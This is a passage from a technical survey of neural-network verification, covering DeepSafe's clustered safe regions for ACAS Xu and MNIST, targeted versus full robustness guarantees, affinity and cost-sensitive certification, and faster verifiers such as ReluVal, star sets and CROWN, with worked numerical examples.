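| 3 | 1.333 | 4.189 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.667 | 4.935 | 14% |
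| 5 | 0.267 | 5.264 | 5% |

In five dimensions, the L1 ball fills 1/(2π²), or about 5%, of the L2 ball with the same radius. This share is the same for ACAS Xu clusters of any size.

The missing 95% consists of inputs that differ from the centroid in several variables at once. If only one variable changes, the L1 ball extends as far as the L2 ball. If all five change equally, each can change by at most r/5, so the L1 ball extends to an L2 distance of only 0.45r. An input at L2 distance r from the centroid lies outside the L1 ball unless it differs in only one variable. Since r is the average distance in the cluster, many of the labelled inputs probably lie outside the region that Reluplex checked.

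Using the average distance as the radius had already shrunk the region. If a cluster's inputs were spread evenly through a five-dimensional ball, their average distance from the centre would be five-sixths of the maximum. A ball with that radius has 40% of the original ball's volume, and the L1 ball inside it has about 2% of the original volume.

A counterexample in the L1 ball shows that the L2 ball is unsafe too, but a proof for the L1 ball leaves most of the L2 ball unchecked. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that a proof holds only for the part they checked, but they don't calculate how small that part is. They suggest using a verifier that supports L2 distance directly.

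Reluplex could also have covered more of the cluster with a different shape. The largest box with equal sides that fits inside the L2 ball extends r/√5 from the centroid in each variable and fills 11% of the ball, about twice as much as the L1 ball does. An L1 ball of radius √5·r contains the whole L2 ball, so a proof for it would cover the entire cluster. But it has 2.8 times the volume of the L2 ball, and a counterexample could lie in the part outside the L2 ball.

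### Forty clusters from one ACAS Xu network

Gopinath and colleagues tested DeepSafe on one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. (In 2017 they mistakenly gave its size as eight hidden layers of 300 ReLUs each, eight times the real total.) They used k-means to divide 2,662,704 labelled inputs into 146 clusters with a single input and 7,100 larger clusters, which had an average of 375 inputs each.

In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) explain that the system's experts listed important values for each of the five input variables. The inputs were a grid of every combination of these values rather than data from recorded flights. The density of a cluster therefore depends on how closely the experts spaced their values, not on how often such encounters occur.

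The labels came from the network under test. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran it on every input in the grid and report that the resulting advisories "were verified", without explaining how. If someone compared each advisory with the lookup table, the labels are as reliable as the table. A less thorough check may have left the network's mistakes in the labels of some clusters. Reluplex could still find inputs between the grid points where the network's advisory differs from the cluster's label, but it could not detect an error that the network makes throughout a cluster.

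Reluplex checked the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours for each:

| Result for the four wrong advisories | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Unsat for all four | 18 |
| Unsat for some, timeout for the others | 9 |
| Timeout for all four | 3 |
| At least one counterexample | 6 |
| Not reported | 4 |

The reported results cover 36 of the 40 clusters, and Gopinath and colleagues do not account for the other four. Domain experts confirmed that the 18 fully safe regions were safe. The 40 clusters were among the densest, which Gopinath and colleagues expected to be the most reliable, so the success rate of 18 out of 40 is weak evidence about the other 7,060.

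By October 2018, the number of proved regions had risen to 177. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that 125 were fully safe and 52 were safe only against particular advisories. They don't say how many clusters Reluplex had checked, how many checks timed out or how many produced counterexamples, so it is unclear whether the success rate had changed.

They describe one of the fully safe regions in detail. Its required advisory is "clear of conflict", and it is an L1 ball of radius 0.28 around the point

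(0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33).

The five numbers are rescaled values for the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the ownship's speed and the intruder's speed.

If the full range of each variable has length 1 after rescaling, this is a large region. The distance to the intruder can change by about 17,000 feet in either direction, or the intruder's heading by about 100 degrees, if the other four variables stay fixed. If all five change equally, the limits are about 3,400 feet and 20 degrees, with each speed changing by 5.6% of its range. The ball fills about 0.046% of the input space and has roughly 18,000 times the volume of the box that Katz and colleagues chose for property 3.

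Clustering found regions much larger than some that experts had written down. These regions may be large partly because "clear of conflict" is the right advisory across large, uniform parts of the input space. Proving such a region safe is still useful because it rules out unnecessary turns anywhere inside it, but the proof doesn't cover encounters where a turn is needed.

### Counterexamples that experts judged minor

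In six of the 40 clusters, Reluplex found inputs to which the network gave an advisory different from the cluster's. These might not all be errors, so Gopinath and colleagues asked the networks' developers, who suggested a further condition. A counterexample was more likely to be valid if the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft matched those of nearby inputs that the network classified correctly, and only the intruder's distance and angle differed.

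Reluplex therefore searched each of the six clusters twice more. In both searches, the heading and the two speeds had fixed values while the position could vary:

- On the *centroid plane*, the three fixed values are those of the centroid, and the radius is still r. Because the centroid is an average, its values may not match those of any labelled input.
- On the *maximum plane*, they are the combination that occurs most often in the cluster. This plane usually misses the centroid by some distance d, so the search uses the smaller radius √(r² − d²), which follows from Pythagoras' theorem and keeps the search inside the L2 ball.

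The second search can include inputs that the original query left out. For example, if the plane is 0.6r from the centroid in a single variable, the formula gives a radius of 0.8r, but the original L1 ball extends only 0.4r along that plane. A counterexample on the maximum plane therefore lies in the cluster's L2 ball, but it may lie outside the L1 ball that Reluplex first checked.

In two of the six clusters, neither search found a counterexample. The network still breaks the original property there, but only at inputs that do not meet the developers' condition. The other four clusters had counterexamples on one or both planes, and the experts accepted these as valid. In the examples that Gopinath and colleagues show, the network advises:

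- strong left where the cluster's advisory is strong right (two examples)
- strong right where it is strong left
- strong right where it is "clear of conflict"

The experts judged the counterexamples to be borderline cases or confined to a small range, and did not consider them important, even though they involved a sharp turn in the wrong direction. This makes sense near a boundary between a left and a right turn, where the two advisories may have almost equal scores. Gopinath and colleagues nevertheless describe the counterexamples as "of interest" in their abstract, and the abstract of the 2018 version keeps the phrase. The experts' judgement suggests that DeepSafe found real but minor errors in this one network.

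The developers' decision to add a condition also suggests that they did not fully trust the hypothesis that all inputs in a cluster share its label. If the hypothesis were true, every counterexample would already have been an error. The clusters produced candidate errors, and people who knew the system decided which ones were actual errors.

### Ten clusters of handwritten digits

For MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues clustered the 60,000 training images with L1 distance, because earlier research had suggested that L2 distance becomes less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Using L1 also let Reluplex check the same kind of ball that the clustering had used, which avoided the loss of volume that occurred in the ACAS Xu experiment.

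The images did not group as well as the ACAS Xu inputs. K-means produced 4,524 clusters with more than one image, averaging about 13 images each, and another 3,029 with a single image, so DeepSafe had no region to check in two-fifths of the clusters. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that single-input and other very small clusters may result from too little training data in that part of the input space, or from irrelevant variables that force the algorithm to keep splitting. In the second case, they propose clustering the values in one of the network's later layers, where fewer, more relevant variables might describe the image.

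Reluplex checked the ten densest clusters, again with a limit of 12 hours each. Each cluster had nine wrong labels, and Reluplex found counterexamples for 88 of the 90 combinations of cluster and wrong label. The two exceptions were in the two densest clusters, one in each, and both involved the wrong label with the lowest score at the centroid. Gopinath and colleagues do not say whether Reluplex proved those two cases or ran out of time, so at most two of the 90 checks ended in a proof.

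None of the ten regions was fully safe, although they were the densest the method could find. Gopinath and colleagues were not surprised, since MNIST networks were already known to be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. They turned the counterexamples back into images and checked them by eye. The examples they show are images of a 1 that the network scores as more like an 8, a 4 or a 3.

The shape of the regions may have contributed to the failures. An L1 ball limits the total change to an image but allows all of it to fall on a few pixels. In a cluster with a radius of 20, twenty pixels could turn from black to white, which is enough to add a short stroke to a 1, and the result may no longer be a 1. Checking by eye can confirm that a particular counterexample still looks like the original digit, but cannot establish the hypothesis for every other image in the region.

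The ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, and the experts' grid covers their ranges systematically. The image classifier has 784 inputs, and 60,000 images are far too few to cover its input space in the same way. The two experiments also used different networks and distance metrics, so they can't isolate the effect of dimension. But they suggest that clustering works best for small controllers with dense, well-labelled data.

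### Using proved regions in a larger system

Păsăreanu and colleagues wanted to use the regions to verify complete systems that contain a neural network. Their approach, *assume-guarantee reasoning*, checks each component separately against a contract, which states what the component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. Together, the contracts should imply that the whole system is safe.

Their example is a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. One contract requires the brakes and the vehicle to bring the car's speed to zero within three seconds if the network reports a red light. Conventional verification tools can check this without analysing the network. The network's contract is a list of safe regions, each with a centroid and a radius, in which every image gets the same label as the centroid. If an image of a red light falls in one of the regions labelled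 red, the network reports red, and the car stops.

The argument doesn't cover images of red lights that fall outside all the proved regions. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is conditional and propose a *run-time guard*, a program that checks whether each new input lies in a proved region and switches the system to a safe fallback if it doesn't. The check is simple because it only requires measuring the distance from the input to each centroid.

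Such a guard is practical only if the regions cover most of the inputs the system encounters. Even if all 177 ACAS Xu regions were as large as the one described above and none overlapped, they would fill only about 8% of the input space. Good coverage seems even less likely for camera images, given the MNIST results. Păsăreanu and colleagues presented the car as an illustration and did not test the method on one.

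*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses DeepSafe as an example and mentions regions in which an ACAS Xu network always advises weak left. Under this guidance, developers should also record which formal techniques they used and why these are suitable for verifying the model with respect to real-world features. For DeepSafe, they would need to justify the assumption that each cluster's label is right throughout its region.

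### Boxes with labels from the lookup table

*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020) used clustering in a way that avoids several of DeepSafe's weaknesses. The study examined networks for ACAS sXu, a related system for small drones. It took the correct labels from the lookup table that the networks were trained to imitate, so a network's own mistakes could not affect the labels.

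The method first groups neighbouring grid points that have the same advisory in the table, then divides each group into boxes. The algorithm takes one point at a time and tries to enlarge an existing box to include it. If the enlarged box would contain a grid point outside the group, the algorithm tries another box, and if none works, it starts a new one. Each box ends at its outermost grid points, which leaves a gap between boxes with different advisories. The boundary where the advisory should change falls in that gap, so the check does not penalise a network for changing its advisory there.

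Irfan and colleagues also measured how much of a region is safe, instead of giving only a yes-or-no result. In DeepSafe, a single counterexample makes an entire cluster unsafe, even if the network is wrong only in a tiny part of it. Irfan and colleagues instead divide a box with a counterexample into four smaller boxes and run the verifier on each. They stop dividing a box when it is proved safe or its sides are down to 5% of each variable's range. The result is the share of the original box's volume that the verifier proved safe. This tends to be an underestimate, because the smallest boxes count as entirely unsafe if they contain any counterexample.

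A typical network had about 71,000 boxes, and Irfan and colleagues tested a random sample of about 1% of the boxes from 45 networks. Most checks took seconds or minutes with Marabou, a newer verifier. All 45 networks had counterexamples, but in the median network 99.66% of the sampled volume was safe. The figure was above 95% for 41 networks, between 80% and 95% for three, and 67.03% for the worst.

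These boxes were a random sample, so the percentages are better evidence about the rest of each network than results from DeepSafe's 40 densest clusters. But they apply only to the space inside the boxes. The gaps between boxes contain the boundaries between advisories, where the kind of counterexample that DeepSafe's experts called borderline would be likely to occur. Irfan and colleagues note that the boxes also leave out some areas not near a boundary, and they left a second pass to recover these areas for future work.

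## Safe against every wrong label, or only against some

DeepSafe's one-label query checks only whether a rival label a can score at least as high as the intended label l anywhere in the region R. An unsat answer proves that the network never outputs a in R. A sat answer comes with a counterexample, but Gopinath and colleagues point out that the network need not label that input a. If l scores 2, a scores 3 and a third label b scores 4, for example, a beats l but the network outputs b.

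### The exact query

To find out whether the network ever chooses a, a verifier has to look for an x in R with

score(x, a) ≥ score(x, k) for every other label k.

Since l is one of the labels k, any input that satisfies this exact query also satisfies the one-label query. So if the one-label query is unsat, the exact query is too, but if the one-label query is sat, the exact query may be sat or unsat.

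For example, a region might have a single input x between 0 and 1, where l scores 1 − x, a scores 0.4 and b scores x. The larger of 1 − x and x is always at least 0.5, so a never has the highest score and the region is targeted safe against a. But the one-label query for a is sat, because at x = 0.7, l scores 0.3 and a scores 0.4.

DeepSafe can therefore miss targeted safe regions. Each of the 88 counterexamples in its MNIST experiment shows that a region is not fully safe, but does not show that the network could assign the label being checked to any input in that region. Some of the regions may have been targeted safe against several labels.

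Other work uses the exact form. Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks, for instance, forbids "clear of conflict" from having the best score of the five advisories. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* defines a targeted guarantee in the same way, for users who can accept a network mistaking an altered picture of a dog for a cat, but not for a truck. One of its tests used an MNIST network and blacked out a 3-by-3 square in the middle of the image. Within three hours, the tool found exactly how large the winning margin for a 2 must be before this change can never turn the answer into a 3.

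The two forms are easy to confuse. *FormuEvo* (2026), which uses network verification as a test problem for optimisation software, describes the task as finding the smallest change that makes a network predict a chosen wrong label. Its formula only requires that label to score at least as high as the true one. The smallest change that meets this requirement is a lower bound on the change needed, because a third label may score higher than both.

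The exact query is easy to write down for a solver such as Reluplex. It takes four linear inequalities instead of one for an ACAS Xu network, and nine for MNIST. It is more awkward for verifiers that work by bounding margins. For the one-label query, they have to show that l's margin over a is positive throughout the region. For the exact query, they have to show that

max over k of [score(x, k) − score(x, a)] > 0 for every x in R,

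and different labels may beat a in different places. In the example above, neither l nor b beats a all the way from 0 to 1. Splitting the region at 0.5 solves the problem, since l beats a on the left and b beats it on the right. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes a way to give such conditions to a verifier by adding a final layer to the network. A layer that outputs the largest of several margins expresses "at least one of these is positive", and a layer that outputs the smallest expresses "all of these are positive", which is the form needed for full safety.

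### Combining the answers

If the exact query is unsat for every rival, the region is fully safe, because no rival ever has the highest score and so l always does. Unsat answers to all the one-label queries prove the same thing, so the choice between the two kinds of query matters only for partial guarantees.

The table shows what follows from some combinations of one-label answers for a network with labels l, a, b and c:

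| a | b | c | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsat | unsat | unsat | The answer is always l |
| sat | unsat | unsat | The answer is always l or a, and a wins or ties at the counterexample |
| sat | timeout | unsat | The region is not fully safe, but the answer is never c |
| timeout | unsat | unsat | The answer is always l or a, and the region may be fully safe |
| timeout | timeout | timeout | Nothing |

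In the third row, the network assigns either a or b to the counterexample, and running the network on it shows which. If the label is b, the same input also answers the query for b.

Nine of DeepSafe's ACAS Xu clusters had both proofs and timeouts, as in the fourth row. For these clusters, the proofs establish which advisories the network never gives in the region. The timeouts leave open whether it ever gives the remaining ones there.

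DeepSafe checks the runner-up at the region's centre first because l's lead over that label is the smallest, so a smaller change in the scores would produce a counterexample. The order is only a guide, since a label that scores low at the centre may score much higher elsewhere in the region. It suits someone who wants to know whether the region is fully safe, because one counterexample shows that it isn't. Someone looking for partial guarantees might do better to start with the lowest-scoring rivals. If all the queries share a time limit, a difficult check of the runner-up could leave too little time to rule out the others.

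### Partial guarantees in a larger proof

Păsăreanu and colleagues propose using partly safe regions, among other results, in proofs about whole systems. But their example of a car that must stop at a red light needs fully safe regions. If a region around an image of a red light is safe only against the label green, the network might label some images in the region yellow, and the contract for the brakes and the vehicle requires a stop only when the network outputs red.

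A stronger contract for the brakes and the vehicle would repair the proof. If the car stops within three seconds whenever the network reports anything other than green, the network needs only a weaker guarantee, that the region is safe against green. However, the car would then also stop at yellow lights that it could have driven through.

### Training a network to keep some labels apart

DeepSafe looks for partial guarantees in a network that already exists. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, instead train a network to provide them. The user lists *affinity sets*, which are groups of labels that the network may confuse with one another. An input x is *affinity robust* at radius ε if, for every input within ε of x, there is some k for which

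- the k labels with the highest scores are the same as at x, and
- those k labels all belong to one affinity set.

The order of the top k labels may change, so the network's answer may change too, but only within the group.

The certificate relies on a limit to how fast scores can change. For each pair of labels j and i, let K be an upper bound on how much the margin of j over i can change per unit of distance, known as a *Lipschitz constant*. Within distance ε, the margin can fall by at most εK. If

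score(x, j) − score(x, i) > εK

for every label j in the top k and every label i outside it, no outside label can overtake the group.

Suppose the network scores strong left 5.0, weak left 4.8, "clear of conflict" 2.0 and the two right turns 1.0 each, where higher is better, and εK is 1 for every pair. Strong left leads weak left by only 0.2, which is less than εK, so the network can't certify strong left alone. Weak left leads "clear of conflict" by 2.8, which is more than εK, so the network can certify that the top two remain strong left and weak left. If the user allows that pair, the input passes. If the network can't certify any permitted group, it rejects the input.

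The Lipschitz constants depend only on the network's weights, so they only need to be computed once. After that, certifying an input takes a single run of the network. Because the constants are often too high, the network may reject safe inputs. Training includes the same test, which teaches the network to separate labels from different groups.

For ACAS Xu, Leino and Fredrikson put the advisories in order from strong left to strong right, with "clear of conflict" in the middle, and allowed confusion only between neighbours. They call this a targeted safe region and attribute the idea to DeepSafe, but DeepSafe's definition rules out one particular wrong label and makes no use of the order. Their results are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations:

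| Column | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Targeted affinity | Only neighbouring advisories may be confused |
| ε | 0.010 | Radius of the L2 ball around each input |
| Verified-robust accuracy | 0.749 ± 0.001 | Share of inputs with both a correct answer and a certificate |
| Rejection rate | 0.195 ± 0.001 | Share of inputs without a certificate |
| Clean accuracy | 0.858 ± 0.002 | Share of inputs with a correct answer, certified or not |

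The network certified its predictions on 80.5% of inputs, but only 74.9% of inputs were both certified and correctly classified. The other 5.6% were certified with the wrong label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in certificates, notes that certification shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

"Correct" here also means only that a prediction agrees with one of the released ACAS Xu networks. The original ACAS Xu data are not public, so Leino and Fredrikson generated random inputs and labelled them with that network, including any mistakes it makes. They chose ε as half the smallest distance they found between two inputs with different labels, which was about 0.02. With more random inputs, some would fall closer to a boundary between advisories, and the same rule would give a smaller ε.

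Leino and Fredrikson compare their method with DeepSafe, which by their account averaged 7.6 hours per successful proof and timed out on 16% of points. Their network certifies a whole batch of inputs in milliseconds. The tasks differ, however, because DeepSafe analysed an existing network, while Leino and Fredrikson trained a new one with three hidden layers of 1,000 units and a different activation function. Their balls are also far smaller. If both studies scaled the inputs in the same way, the "clear of conflict" region described by Păsăreanu and colleagues has about 870,000 times the volume of one of these balls.

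The method also worked on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images with ten land-use labels. Some images fit more than one label, such as those showing a highway crossing a river. A network trained for ordinary robustness was certified and correct on 74.9% of the images. This rose to 79.8% when Leino and Fredrikson allowed confusion with "highway" and "river", and to 81.9% when they also allowed the two crop labels to be grouped. Part of any such gain comes from the weaker requirement.

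### Guarantees by group, cost and class

Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, apply the idea of permitted groups to existing networks. In their example, a verifier has bounded a road-sign classifier's score for "stop" between 1 and 3 and its score for "yield" between 2 and 4. The ranges overlap, so the bounds don't show which sign scores higher. But if every other sign's highest possible score is below 2, the answer must be one of these two. That is enough for a user who only needs the network to recognise a safety-critical sign, but a user who needs the exact label has to continue the search.

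They tested this on 50 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a limit of 100 seconds per check. Each pixel value could change by up to 2/255 of its range:

| Confusion allowed | Exact label proved | Only the group proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
| Within four smaller groups | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Among animals or among vehicles | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

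With the broadest groups, the verifier proved a guarantee for 45 of the 50 images instead of 27, and timeouts fell from 12 to 4.

Groups treat all forbidden mistakes as equally bad. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, published at a conference in 2025, let the user give each mistake its own cost. Their method builds on *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the network's most frequent answer. If the correct label wins on a share p of the copies and a harmful label gets a share q, the harmful label cannot win within an L2 distance of

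(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)],

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An ordinary certificate uses the runner-up's share for q, even if confusing it with the correct label would be harmless. With σ = 0.5, suppose the correct label gets 60% of the copies, a harmless runner-up 35% and the harmful label 1%. The ordinary radius is 0.16, but the radius against the harmful label is 0.64. In practice the method estimates these shares from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and it applies to the smoothed classifier rather than to the original network.

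Training for a specific mistake increased the gain. In a CIFAR-10 test that treated one confusion between classes as harmful, Xin and colleagues certified 92.4% of the relevant images at radius 0.5, compared with 58.0% for the best method trained for ordinary robustness. Overall accuracy was similar. Results were much weaker on photographs of skin lesions, where mistaking a malignant lesion for a benign one carried ten times the penalty of the reverse. The method certified 34.4% of the cost-sensitive images, compared with 21.1% for the best ordinary method, and it recognised only 41.3% of the malignant lesions. Certification can protect a correct diagnosis from small changes to the image, but it doesn't help when the network has already misclassified the lesion.

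Overall percentages can also hide large differences between classes. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes a network that decides whether the person in a photograph is smiling. At high noise levels, standard smoothing seemed to certify 45% of the images, but nearly all the certificates were for "no smile". *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) reports results by class and shows a similar imbalance. For one type of anomaly, it proved the classifier robust in parts of the input space for some classes but found no such part for another class. For a second type of anomaly, it found none for any class.

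### Who decides which mistakes are tolerable?

One objection to partial guarantees is that a mistake may be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the groups depend on the analyst's judgement, but say this is normal in verification, where properties come from knowledge of the particular system. They also vary the requirements by situation. For a simulated robot that follows a person, they set different limits on speed and turning for each of three dangerous situations.

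The reply is fair, since even a proof of full safety depends on someone's choice of region and label. But a grouping that applies everywhere and in both directions can permit serious errors. A group containing the labels "green" and "yellow" allows a classifier to read a green light as yellow, which is tolerable, but also to read a yellow light as green, which could send a car into crossing traffic. The ACAS Xu affinity sets allow confusion between "clear of conflict" and a weak turn in every encounter, including the close, head-on ones where property 3 forbids "clear of conflict". In the CIFAR-10 test, "horse" belongs to both the mammals and the land vehicles, so mistaking a car for a horse counts as acceptable.

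One-label queries and cost tables avoid part of this problem because they treat each direction of confusion separately, and a query can also be limited to one region. A proof about the larger system can go further by testing the judgement about which errors are harmful. If the car provably stops whether the network reports red or yellow, confusing red with yellow can't make it run a red light. For ACAS Xu, such a proof would have to follow both aircraft through the encounter, because the harm from one wrong advisory depends on how they move and what the network advises next.

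## 2018 to 2021: faster proofs by bounding outputs and splitting regions

DeepSafe sent all its queries to Reluplex, which often took hours to answer one. From 2018, researchers built much faster verifiers that compute a lower bound on the margin, a number that the margin cannot fall below anywhere in the region. If the bound is positive, the intended label beats its rival throughout the region. Otherwise, the bound may just be too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into smaller parts and bounds each one, a procedure called *branch and bound*. Tools differ in how they compute the bounds and what they split.

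### Interval bounds

A small example can show how the methods compare. A network has one input x between 0 and 1, and the intended label's margin over its only rival is

m = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5).

Up to x = 0.5, the term ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero, and the margin falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Beyond that point both ReLUs rise at the same rate, so the margin stays at 0.1. The smallest margin is therefore 0.1, and the region is safe.

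The simplest method is *interval arithmetic*, which computes the range of each ReLU separately. Here ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The method then combines the worst case of each, 1 and 0, even though they can't occur at the same x. The resulting lower bound, 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4, is too loose to prove the property.

Splitting the region at 0.5 settles the left half, where the bound is 0.6 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.1. On the right half the bound is still −0.4, so the verifier has to keep splitting. For a piece that starts at a and has width w, the bound is

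0.6 − (a + w) + (a − 0.5) = 0.1 − w.

Only pieces narrower than 0.1 give a positive bound. Repeated halving first produces such pieces at a width of 0.0625, when the right half is split into eight. Including failed attempts, the verifier computes 17 bounds for a network with two ReLUs. If the margin on the right half were 0.001 instead of 0.1, that half would need 512 pieces.

### Symbolic intervals

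ReluVal, the tool introduced in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, avoids much of this work by writing bounds as formulas in the network's inputs. A formula passes unchanged through a ReLU that is active throughout the region and becomes zero at one that is inactive throughout. If a ReLU could be in either state, it is called *unstable*, and ReluVal usually replaces the formula with a range from zero to the highest possible value.

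On the right half of the example, both ReLUs are active, so the margin is 0.6 − x + (x − 0.5). The x terms cancel, leaving 0.1, so this half needs no further splitting. On the whole interval, though, ReLU(x − 0.5) is unstable. ReluVal replaces it with the range from 0 to 0.5, and the bound is −0.4 again. ReluVal needs one split and three bounds, compared with 17 bounds for plain intervals.

When ReluVal has to split, it halves the range of the input with the greatest estimated influence on the output. It estimates influence from the output's rate of change and the width of the input's range. It also runs the network at the midpoint of each piece to look for a counterexample. Compared with plain intervals and splitting, choosing the most influential input cut the running time by 96%, and symbolic formulas cut it by 99.99%. The formulas roughly halved the average number of successive splits,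 which saves so much time because each extra level of splitting can double the number of pieces.

### ReluVal against Reluplex

ReluVal's developers ran both tools on the ten ACAS Xu properties that Katz and colleagues had written and on five new ones. ReluVal was about 200 times faster on average. The table shows some of the results, with times in seconds:

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Speed-up |
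|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 443,560 | 14,603 | over 30 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1 |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
| 7 | 1 | over 86,400 | 9,240 | over 9 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 11 | 2,165 |

Reluplex had not settled Property 1 after more than five days, but ReluVal settled it for all 45 networks in about four hours. The tests ran on a server without a graphics processor (GPU), and the paper gives the server's core count as 8 in one place and 16 in another. Part of the gain came from using more of the machine, because ReluVal can spread the pieces of a region over all the cores, while Reluplex doesn't work in parallel.

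The speed-up also varied widely between properties. If each Reluplex timeout is counted as the full time limit, the median speed-up over the 15 properties is 107, but the total time fell by a factor of only about 8.5. ReluVal gained little speed on property 2, which took up two-thirds of its total time.

ReluVal was also better at finding violations than a leading gradient-based attack, which starts from a chosen input and changes it step by step. On 40 ACAS Xu problems that had counterexamples, ReluVal found one every time, while the attack succeeded on 24 when it started from 50 random inputs and on 6 when it started from 10.

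ReluVal can also keep splitting a region after finding the first counterexample, to identify which parts are safe. One test used the network for a previous advisory of strong left and zero time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The intruder was ahead and slightly to the left, flying almost directly towards the ownship, and both aircraft were moving at 10 feet per second. The property required the network to advise strong right at every distance from 400 to 10,000 feet. ReluVal proved this up to 6,402 feet and found violations beyond that distance.

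This violation may not be a dangerous error. At such low speeds, aircraft 6,402 feet apart would take more than five minutes to meet, so a different advisory could be reasonable. Properties 5 and 6 also assume that the ownship flies at 100 feet per second or faster, so the network may not have been designed for such low speeds. Two similar tests also found ranges with violations.

### Star sets

ReluVal encloses the possible outputs in a range that may be too wide. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, compute the set of possible outputs exactly. They describe sets of points as *stars*. A star has a centre c, some vectors v₁ to vₖ, and a list of linear inequalities that limit the coefficients t₁ to tₖ. It contains every point

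c + t₁v₁ + … + tₖvₖ

whose coefficients satisfy the inequalities.

Stars let the verifier compute the linear part of a layer with little work. It multiplies the centre and the vectors by the weight matrix and adds the constants to the centre, while the inequalities stay the same. At an unstable ReLU, it splits the star in two by adding an inequality to each part. The ReLU leaves the active part unchanged and outputs zero on the inactive part. Splitting at n ReLUs could produce up to 2ⁿ stars, but Tran and colleagues found far fewer in practice.

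In the example, the input star has a single coefficient t, equal to x. The verifier splits it at ReLU(x − 0.5) into two stars, which give the exact margin: 0.6 − t for t from 0 to 0.5, and 0.1 for t from 0.5 to 1.

Because the coefficients still refer to the input, the verifier can trace any violation back to the inputs that cause it. If the property required a margin above 0.2, the verifier would find the complete set of counterexamples, from x = 0.4 to x = 1. Tran and colleagues demonstrated this with an altered version of property 3 on one ACAS Xu network. Of the 421 output stars, 60 violated the altered property, and computing the full set of counterexamples took about a second. The network satisfies the original property, so this was not a new safety violation.

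They also developed a faster, approximate method that never cuts a star. If the input z of an unstable ReLU lies between l and u, the method allows any output y in the triangle defined by

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Tran and colleagues compared both methods with Reluplex and two other ways of enclosing a ReLU on 17 ACAS Xu problems, all of them safe:

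| Method | Cores | Proved | Average speed-up over Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | 90 | 17 | 19 |
| Approximate stars (triangles) | 1 | 16 | 118 |
| One line above and one below | 1 | 6 | 150 |
| Parallelograms | 1 | 5 | 12,734 |

The exact method was faster than Reluplex mainly because it used 90 cores of a 96-core cloud machine. On one problem, Tran and colleagues report that it took 790 seconds on a single core and 80 seconds on ten, compared with 653 seconds for Reluplex. Their version of property 2 also seems to differ from the original, because they report four networks as safe when Katz and colleagues' results allow at most one of those four to be safe.

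The exact method did not scale to larger image classifiers. It ran out of time after an hour on four networks with 250 to 4,000 ReLUs. On an MNIST network with 140 ReLUs, it found that the largest safe change to every pixel was 0.0036, while approximate stars could prove safety only up to 0.00269.

### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

Most of the fastest verifiers today use a simpler *linear relaxation*, which bounds each unstable ReLU with one straight line above and one below. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version called CROWN. Its upper line is the top of the triangle. Its lower line is αz, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1, because ReLU(z) is never below αz for these slopes.

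CROWN works backwards from the margin. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs, then replaces each unstable ReLU with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function a·x + d that never exceeds the true margin. On an L∞ ball with centre c and radius r, the smallest value of this function is

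a·c + d − r Σ |aᵢ|,

so the verifier doesn't need a solver.

In the example, ReLU(x) is active on the whole interval. ReLU(x − 0.5) is unstable and has a positive weight, so CROWN replaces it with α(x − 0.5):

m ≥ 0.6 − x + α(x − 0.5).

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 1, where it equals −0.4 + 0.5α. A slope of α = 0 gives the bound of −0.4, but α = 1 gives 0.1, which proves the whole region safe without splitting it.

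A good choice of slope can therefore replace many splits. Neurify, ReluVal's successor, described in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line. In the example, this slope is 0.5 and the bound is −0.15. Liu and colleagues point out that the resulting range isn't always contained in ReluVal's. For instance, the lower line can go below zero, although a ReLU's output never does. On average, though, Neurify's relaxation removed about 60% of the remaining error.

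CROWN bounds each ReLU between two lines and chooses the lower line's slope separately for each ReLU. Zhang and colleagues certified distances up to 26% larger than those from an earlier method that gave both lines the same slope. Their program could bound the outputs of a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method also works for networks that use smooth functions in place of the ReLU.

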